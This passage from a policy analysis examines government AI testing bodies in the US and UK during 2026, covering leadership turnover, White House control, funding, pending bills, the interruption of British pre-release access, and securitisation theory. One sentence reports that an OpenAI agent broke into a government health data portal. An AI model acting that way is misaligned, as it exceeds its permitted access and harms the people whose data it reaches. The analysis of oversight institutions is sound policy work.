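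Liu admits that the assessors would add time and expense, which she considers manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts. The added time could still be a problem in a 30-day review. A more basic weakness is that the centers depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the agency whose judgment they were checking. They would probably catch technical errors, such as a broken tool or a badly chosen threshold, but they would be less likely to object publicly if officials ignored them. The public would still not see the results. The proposal is a sensible first step, but it would be more convincing if the assessors had to publish a summary.

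### Secrecy and the security framing of 2025

Lutnick recast the center around national security in June 2025, but the secrecy was probably not a natural result of that change. Over the following year, before Trump signed the order, the center published three evaluations of Chinese models under the same framing, including some results unflattering to American industry. The British institute also kept publishing detailed hacking results after Kyle renamed it.

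Some of the secrecy also predates the national security framing. Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, so a classified benchmark would have been no surprise under him either. In 2026, for the first time, officials used a classified test to decide which models the government would ask to review, and hid the unclassified procedure around it.

In the spring of 2026, models became good enough at hacking to frighten officials, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent won more influence over testing for people concerned with security. The models' hacking ability explains why officials wanted secret tests, but not why they withheld a list of rules, since a more capable model does not make a confidentiality clause more dangerous to publish. The shift in influence explains that better. The Journal reported that analysts thought the center was unlikely to keep sharing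 its findings if security agencies gained more control.

Lutnick's 2025 description of the center probably made the halt easier without causing it. He had defined its main tests as national security work and had not promised to publish findings, so officials who wanted to stop publication a year later did not have to break a commitment or argue that the work had become a national security matter. If the center had had a legal duty to publish, it could have cited that duty in response to Cairncross's instruction.

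## Who leads, funds and directs the American center

Chris Fall had been the center's director for about two months when White House officials reportedly told it, in June 2026, to stop publishing its assessments of models. He resigned that summer. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had held the job for four days. A director that new has little standing to refuse an instruction, especially when no law sets out the center's purpose.

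### Three directors between April and August

Burns was a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him in April, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. This is plausible, given the company's dispute with the government over military uses of its models, but Transformer quotes no official confirming it. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that the director was fired within days, but gives no reason.

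Fall, who took over the same month, had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. The Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after about three months but did not say why, according to Financial Express (2026). There is no evidence that he left because of the halt to publication or the quarrels over who should run AI testing, though both are obvious possible reasons.

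In August Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He already headed NIST, the center's much larger parent agency, so he runs both and supervises himself. In early November the center still had no permanent director.

The Commerce Secretary had chosen the first director, but Burns's removal suggests that by April 2026 the White House had the final say over who led the center.

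### The reporting line to the White House

The center's director formally answers to the head of NIST, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, a White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

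A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. If this is right, Lutnick had been sharing control of the center since the spring, before Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or the executive order on testing, and the White House did not take it from an unwilling department in October.

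The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who did not want to be named in case current staff suffered for it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

The two reports may describe the same arrangement. They rest on different unnamed sources, including a serving White House official in the first, so the general account is probably right. Details such as whether the three officials have physically moved, and whether they still report to Raman as well, are much less certain. An "informal" arrangement is also a problem in itself, because if nobody has written down what the White House may tell the center to do, Congress and the public can't check whether the White House has gone too far.

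The arrangement also depends on who holds a few jobs. On 19 November officials announced that Cairncross was leaving. A person familiar with the decision said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him as acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Neither article mentions the center, so it is unclear whether Davies also took over his part in running it.

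### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the group's reported charter, under which Clayton has three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks takes part from outside. None of the people named comes from the center or the Commerce Department, though the list may be incomplete.

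The Force has a broader remit than the June order on testing, which covered only hacking. Its report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. The charter also proposes asking whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

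At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last sounds close to loss of control. The center has tested models for the first two since 2024. The council may well ask the center's staff for help, but it is telling that the Force did not assign the study to the government's own testers.

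Clayton said the meeting had also set out how to make sure companies carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six technology companies signed this one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September, making promises that include internal controls and outside audits. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Companies can limit these evaluators' access or drop them, so there is a good case for a public tester. But the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord or whether the center will help.

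### The second renaming

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications and "non-statutory documents". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the term captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but in the order it is just a new name for AI.

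The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The press was using the name by 12 October. NIST had edited its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. In November, the Defense Department turned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office into the Super Intelligence Office.

This renaming means less than the one in 2025, when Lutnick also published a new list of tasks. The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. It also leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. The center's new name came from a government-wide change of vocabulary, so it is poor evidence of a new view about testing. The reported move to the White House, which became public in the same weeks, matters far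 more.

### Budget and staff

Congress gave the center $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Sources disagree about how this compares with British funding, mostly because they count different things.

| | Associated Press | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| American money counted | $10 million a year from Congress | About $15 million: the same $10 million plus half of a two-year loan |
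| British institute's budget in comparison | About eight times as large | Almost six times as large |
| British budget this implies | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

The loan is $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. A budget figure that includes the loan better reflects what the center can spend in 2026 but overstates the money it can expect every year. With or without the loan, the British institute has far more money, although the companies whose models both bodies test are mostly American.

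Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center, a smaller gap than the one in funding. The center's staff are reputedly very good and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

Testing also takes more work than it used to. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get that right and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers now have to check every step. As models take on more tasks, a center with a flat budget can test each one less thoroughly.

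In July Kratsios told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", because people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to attract experts for temporary "tours of duty". Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who questioned him, thought the center would need closer to $100 million a year.

### Political control or more influence

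Supporters of a closer link to the White House think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since the center played only a small part in the decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and officials who work beside the President's advisers are harder to overlook. CNA reports that the center also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, although Trump did not mention the center in the June order.

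Transformer attributes the British institute's greater influence partly to its links across government. Jade Leung, who works at the institute, also advises the Prime Minister, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute has kept publishing its results, so a testing body can work closely with political leaders without being silenced.

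Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, says the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the Super Intelligence Force suggests that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring "executive discretion and secrecy". He thinks this approach pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

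The evidence from 2026 favours the critics. The White House removed a director, and Cairncross, one of the two officials named in October, reportedly helped to stop the center's publications. The promised benefits are still only possibilities because Congress, which sets the regular budget, has not raised it. There is no public example of officials changing a test result, but the critics' fear of altered findings is harder to dismiss while the center is not publishing its findings on American models.

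### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The executive branch created the center, and a president could abolish it without asking Congress. Several bills would change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with sponsors from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later.

The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third new name in two years. The details below come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and relate to the five questions about independence.

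- **Appointment and removal:** the Commerce Secretary would appoint a suitably experienced director within three months. The bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal.
- **Money:** Congress would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, although it would still have to vote the money separately.
- **Access to models:** testing would remain voluntary.
- **Publication:** the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to.
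- **Duty to act:** nobody would have to follow the findings, and the center would have no power to regulate.

The bill would therefore protect the center's existence much better than its independence. The publication clause would help a little, because it leaves the decision to the director. If it had been law in June, Fall could have cited it when the White House wanted the assessments stopped, but officials could still have replaced him.

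Another clause could make publication harder. It would bar the center from releasing information from a company without the company's consent, and bar any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should encourage companies to be open with the testers. But a company might argue that the clause also covers the results of testing its unreleased model, and the bill does not clearly rule that out.

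The most useful change may be a modest one that gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy involving several agencies, and the right to send findings straight to the National Security Council. In June 2026, that would have entitled the center to join the discussions about Fable 5. The center would gain the influence that supporters of moving it to the White House want, while staying in the Commerce Department.

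Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. He also withdrew a proposal to let the center hire more than 15 experts at specially high salaries. The law would expire after five years, so the center would have to ask Congress to renew it.

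### The wider bills and their prospects

The AI Security and Innovation Act covers part of a much larger plan, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published as a 269-page draft on 4 June. The draft would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations to audit the largest developers. A rival plan, the American AI Security Act, would give the tests to the NSA instead. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

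| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a developer's work | The center, if the developer agrees | Private auditors licensed by the center | The NSA, before release |
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes |
| Must it act on the findings? | No | No | Generally yes |
| Progress by late November 2026 | Approved in committee | Split into 11 bills | Sent to two committees |

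Only Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would generally make a release depend on the findings, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. The bill would also leave the most important tests with an intelligence agency and cover only cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

The Great American AI Act met resistance over a different provision, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Most Democrats found it too broad, and trade unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills, with the audits going into the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September the full House had not voted on any of them, though Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee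 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before then, with $100 million a year for the center. Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses.

Starting over might not hurt the center much. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, and senators from both parties introduced their own bill in February to give the center a legal basis. The dispute over state laws is a bigger obstacle than any objection to the center, so a separate bill probably has the better chance. Trump would still have to sign it, and his staff would lose some of their freedom to decide when to involve the center.

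## Britain's access to American models is interrupted, September and October 2026

The British institute relies on developers' consent to test their models, and because the most important developers are American, it also depends on what the American government asks of them. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its newest restricted model, and the press then learned that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American officials had tested them. Access resumed in October, but neither government is known to have published terms.

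In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the British institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Some developers were therefore withholding models before Trump returned to office and before either institute changed its name. In July 2026, after Lutnick's order against Anthropic, the committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies.

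### The missing Mythos model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of testing before a release. In April the institute had been the only government body outside America with access to Mythos Preview.

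The Financial Times was the first to report the story. According to a summary in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a British government source said national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation. In August, the Financial Times had reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

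Anthropic's announcement was consistent with that suspicion. The company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It did not say who had decided to exclude foreigners.

On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons about the missing model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, before its public release. This counts substantially in the government's favour. Within the same few days, the institute was able to test one American company's best hacking model but not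 another's.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, made the same point about Astra in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He also wrote that "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, so Anthropic had not singled out the institute. De Zoete added that the institute's relationships with developers let it test a range of models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. That wording allows for the institute occasionally missing a model, perhaps because version 5.1 adds little to version 5. But the institute can't know how much a new version adds until it has tested it.

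### The American reason and the British reply

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, then led by Sean Cairncross, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether the institute had tested any of the three.

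The news came at a bad time for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York, where he met Trump and proposed that the institute play a leading part in AI safety worldwide. Trump dismissed any worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the government wants its own defenders to use it first. It also had a recent reason to worry, because the day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA.

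This is a good reason to make customers wait, but it applies less to testers, because a test inside the institute does not put a model on the market. British testers have also made American models safer by finding weaknesses that the developers then fixed. If the release date stays the same, each day of American review could leave British testers with one day less. The institute had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a week's delay could have prevented that test.

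American officials could have made a stronger case on two grounds. Some of the institute's riskier testing was still paused in late September after its July incident. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and American officials might reasonably hesitate to give a foreign intelligence service, even a friendly one, an early look at a tool that can find flaws in American software. Mint suggests a similar worry about foreign governments in general, but no American official is known to have given either reason.

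The official also said that having American officials review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished their review. OpenAI and Anthropic may instead have treated the request differently, since it was only a request. Anthropic had more reason to be careful after the export order in June.

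In reply, the British government said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them by itself. The Cabinet Office had used the same sentence on 9 September, before the request became public, so it was probably a prepared line. The Americans had not refused to cooperate. They wanted to go first, and the British government gave no reason in its statement why they shouldn't. In private, British officials played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely together.

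### How access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had restored British access to new models after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Narayan confirmed this the next day. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned "after 17 days", but that is the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The interruption lasted longer, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement on 1 September, almost six weeks before The Telegraph's story.

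Few of the terms are public. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the institute can again test leading models before release, reversing an American policy that had required White House approval first. The Indian Express reports that access still depends on voluntary agreements with the developers. Nobody has said whether American officials still test first, how much time the British get, or whether Britain offered anything in return. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. That sounds more like an informal understanding than a written agreement, and new officials in Washington could easily drop it.

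Ministers were now announcing the return of access to American models, although they had earlier acknowledged only that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1 and had not confirmed any wider loss.

Narayan named only one model as under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That is weak evidence that the request had been withdrawn, because Politico had reported that the request was addressed to OpenAI and Anthropic. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is much better evidence, at least for OpenAI, because the institute had that model before its release. Neither test shows that Anthropic had resumed supplying its models or that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

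### Who runs the institute

The institute's website calls it a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026 that description was apparently out of date. Narayan held posts in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office was answering press questions about the institute. Burnham had also given him a seat at the cabinet table. This may have helped in October, when the institute needed someone to argue for it in Washington, but it also ties the institute more closely to the government of the day.

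The institute has no founding statute, so no Act of Parliament specifies who appoints its director, how long the director serves, or on what grounds a minister can remove one. Transformer reported that a former GCHQ official became interim director in September 2025. This was apparently Adam Beaumont, whom AISI named as its director that December. De Zoete was in charge by September 2026, and by the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It is not publicly known who chose any of them. The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the American center. Nothing similar has happened in Britain, but the law would do little to prevent it.

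Putting Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, in charge was an obvious step for an institute that now had "Security" in its name, since GCHQ knows a great deal about hacking. The institute does not seem to have become more secretive under him, although GCHQ is secretive and has an interest in using the flaws it finds. In the last two months of 2025, the institute published its first misalignment tests of named models and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The appointment is better evidence of the government's priorities than of any interference with the results.

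### Who decides what the public reads

The institute publishes most of its results on its own website, but no law requires it to publish them or gives its director the final say on publication. No minister is known to have blocked a finding. The known gaps in what it has published are the biology results of 2024 and the details of successful jailbreaks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The public can read about some of these, mainly in the developers' system cards.

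The institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks from AI. He asked the institute to release the letter on 30 November, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. His office also published the letter, under the name of the AI Security Institute (2026).

The directors' letter was more guarded than Burnham's own remarks. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that on the current path AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Readers could compare the two because he released the letter. But a prime minister could choose not to release a letter that was unhelpful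 to him, and no rule would require the directors to publish it themselves.

On 7 September Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to meet the institute almost two months earlier but had received no confirmation until that week. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. The institute had been dealing with its July incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay. Still, a committee of MPs is one of the few outside bodies that can question the testers publicly.

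### Proposals for legal powers

Ministers had not promised the institute legal powers when asked about them. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd was asked in the Lords whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and she described its commitment to research. Asked about mandatory testing the same day, Narayan said that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament.

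Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for an AI Bill and a single regulator. It objected that regulators could not test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that the institute had "no statutory power" (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The proposed regulator would be able to test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). It could also issue codes of practice and impose sanctions (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

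The committee's proposal would bring discrimination back into the state's oversight of AI. The committee counts unequal treatment as one of three main risks, along with loss of privacy and the difficulty of challenging a decision made with AI, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A regulator with the proposed powers could address bias, which Kyle removed from the institute's work, without the institute having to change its priorities.

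The plan raises privacy problems, which the Information Commissioner's Office, the enforcer of data protection law, told the committee were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam and colleagues, who are lawyers, doubt that one regulator could know enough about industries as different as healthcare and legal services. They also point out that developers keep updating their systems after release, so a single check before launch would soon be out of date.

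In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to the committee that had written to de Zoete, asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, to enforce the rules. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable.

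Keeping the testers and the regulator apart seems wise. Developers may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them, and a testing body that also bans products has a reason to defend its earlier decisions. But the institute would still need a guaranteed right to see the models, or a way to get them through the regulator. Otherwise it would continue to depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, because only the new regulator would have legal powers.

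On 30 November, Burnham said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

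| | Human rights committee, September | Business committee, November | Burnham, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | AI Bill | AI Safety and Security Bill | International agreement |
| Who would check the models | A new regulator | Independent evaluators, backed by a new regulator | Independent experts |
| Would developers have to give access? | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems | No British legal duty announced |
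| Who could stop a release? | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody named |

Burnham announced more work for the institute but no legal powers. He offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. The recent budget had put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, but the money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly puts duties on organisations that attackers might hit, such as hospitals and data centres. Narayan (2026) had said in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that "we will legislate wherever necessary", so ministers had not ruled out a law on testing.

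A British law would have been of limited help in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so the institute might have had to wait until the company wanted British customers. If the American government had used export controls, as it did in June, Anthropic would have faced conflicting legal duties and would very probably have obeyed its own government.

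A law would have been more useful against an informal request like the one Politico reported. OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required them to let the institute test any model they planned to sell in Britain. American officials would then have had to give way or issue a formal order, which is easier to challenge. The officials might also have treated the law as one of the burdensome foreign rules that Lutnick had told the American center to resist.

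Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British companies that check AI systems, partly through Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other countries' institutes already use. It could also study how to verify international agreements on AI and how to trace the actions of agents. These are sensible uses of its staff, and Washington could not stop them with a request to two companies. But helping British companies sell their services would give the institute an industry to promote, as the American center has. Ministers also would not learn from any of this work what the next Mythos can do before criminals or hostile states get something similar.

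## Other explanations for the changes, and institutes in other countries

By late 2026, American officials had restricted two of Anthropic's models, kept the rules of their testing process secret and asked developers to make British testers wait, citing security each time. These actions may not all stem from 2025, when Kyle and Lutnick presented AI testing as security work. In the same two years, Trump replaced Biden, models became much better at hacking, and the White House made global dominance in AI a national aim. Any of these might have led to similar changes even if the institutes had kept their old names.

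### Securitisation theory

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of what a security framing does. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and others accept this, however dangerous the issue is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks. Most people accept the accidents as normal, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

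In the theory, a minister or similar figure declares that something with a claim to survive, often the state, faces an existential threat. The audience may be the public or a political, military or economic elite. If it agrees, the minister can take emergency measures outside the normal rules. Without that agreement, the declaration is only an attempt, which Buzan and his colleagues call a "securitising move". They were wary of the process because it takes decisions away from ordinary debate. Some critics reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, are serious enough to justify it.

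Neither government declared an emergency in 2025, which counts heavily against the theory on a strict reading. Lutnick hardly attempted a securitising move. His statement promised to free AI developers from restrictive standards, which a minister who thought the technology threatened the nation's survival would not usually do.

Even without emergency powers, the theory would gain support if officials cited a threat to skip a normally required step and the people who could object let them. Lutnick's export order of June 2026 comes closest, since he may have skipped a legally required consultation. But members of Congress questioned the order, cybersecurity experts sided with Anthropic, and he lifted the last controls within three weeks. The secrecy around the testing framework has lasted longer and is better evidence for the theory. The British institute is evidence against the theory because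 it has published detailed hacking results ever since Kyle put "Security" in its name.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use a finer scale in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* to code 25 American texts on AI by officials, experts and journalists. Threat-based texts name an adversary and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and justify precautions. The scale distinguishes both from normal politics, in which people weigh one good against another. A national security commission's 2019 report mentioned China 696 times. Militarisation made up about 11% of that report's codings and regulation about 3%, compared with under 2% and about 20% in Biden's 2023 order.

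On this scale, Kyle's announcement was mostly risk-based, since he cited measured trends and proposed research. Lutnick's 2025 statement combined some mention of adversaries with the familiar argument that rules hold back innovation. His export order a year later was plainly threat-based, because he named the military intelligence services of China and Russia and acted within a day of hearing about the problem. If language mattered in the United States, the important change came with that order in June 2026 rather than with the institute's new name.

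Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found more threat-based documents from Trump's first term than from Biden's, but their sample was only 25 texts and they call this result inconclusive. They last revised the article on 2 June 2025, the day before Lutnick announced the American institute's new name, so they did not fit their categories to that change. They also cite Leung's 2019 prediction that governments would restrict AI developers on national security grounds, particularly through export controls, as Lutnick did seven years later.

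### Three rival explanations

If the security framing caused the changes, we would expect the changes to have come soon after the institutes were renamed, and the institutes to have stopped testing for risks that involve no attacker. The other explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | When changes should come | What testers should drop |
|---|---|---|
| Security framing | Soon after each renaming | Risks without an attacker, such as bias and loss of control |
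| Change of government | In a new government's first months | Subjects that the new government associates with its opponents |
| Rise in models' hacking ability | From spring 2026 | Nothing on principle, but hacking tests may crowd out other work |
| Competition between states | After a rival's advance | Tests that delay or embarrass domestic developers |

The change of government best explains the American events of 2025. NIST changed its instructions to research partners within about two months of Trump's return, and Lutnick recast the institute within five months. The U.S. Department of Commerce said Lutnick's plans were made "under the direction of President Trump". The new government dropped fairness, which Republicans associated with Biden, and kept the tests for hacking and weapons, which Republicans had no reason to dislike.

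This explanation fits Britain less well. Labour had been in power for seven months when Kyle renamed the institute, and it had taken office planning stricter rules for developers rather than a narrower remit for the testers. Still, Kyle told Parliament that national security was a key pillar of Labour's Plan for Change, so the new government's priorities may have had some influence. The change of government in Washington is at least as likely to have influenced what he said about bias.

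The jump in hacking ability in 2026 came too late to explain either renaming. A milder version of this explanation does apply to Britain, since Kyle cited 18 months of rising capabilities. The jump also explains the timing of Trump's 2026 executive order and its focus on hacking, but not who took charge. Most of the officials whom Transformer lists in the White House's first discussions about Mythos had economic or administrative jobs, such as the Treasury secretary and the staff secretary. Officials worried only about hacking would probably have invited more people who understood it.

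Competition with China explains why the American center began evaluating Chinese models and was instructed to resist foreign regulation. But it is a poor explanation for the export order, which took two of America's best models away from American customers. It also explains little of the change in Britain, whose institute mostly tests models from American companies and has publicly assessed few Chinese ones.

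The best test of the security framing itself is whether it explains which risks the British institute dropped. The institute removed bias from its remit, as the framing would suggest, but kept loss of control, which can arise without an attacker. The framing could still cover loss of control if the institute counts the model as the attacker, but a definition that broad does little to limit what the institute tests.

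The framing therefore probably had a smaller part in these events than its critics suggest. It helped make crime a larger part of the British institute's work. In the United States, it gave Lutnick a legal ground for his export order, which required a danger to national security, and gave officials a ready-made reason for withholding documents. But officials still had to decide to use the law and withhold the documents.

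### Safety and security as aims

Scholars disagree about where safety ends and security begins. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates them by intention. Safety deals with unintended failures and security with deliberate attacks, and each has its own methods. Engineers trying to prevent accidents study how a system fails in normal use, while those trying to prevent attacks have to imagine an intelligent opponent. The distinction is useful, but misuse fits it badly, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud acts deliberately without attacking the chatbot.

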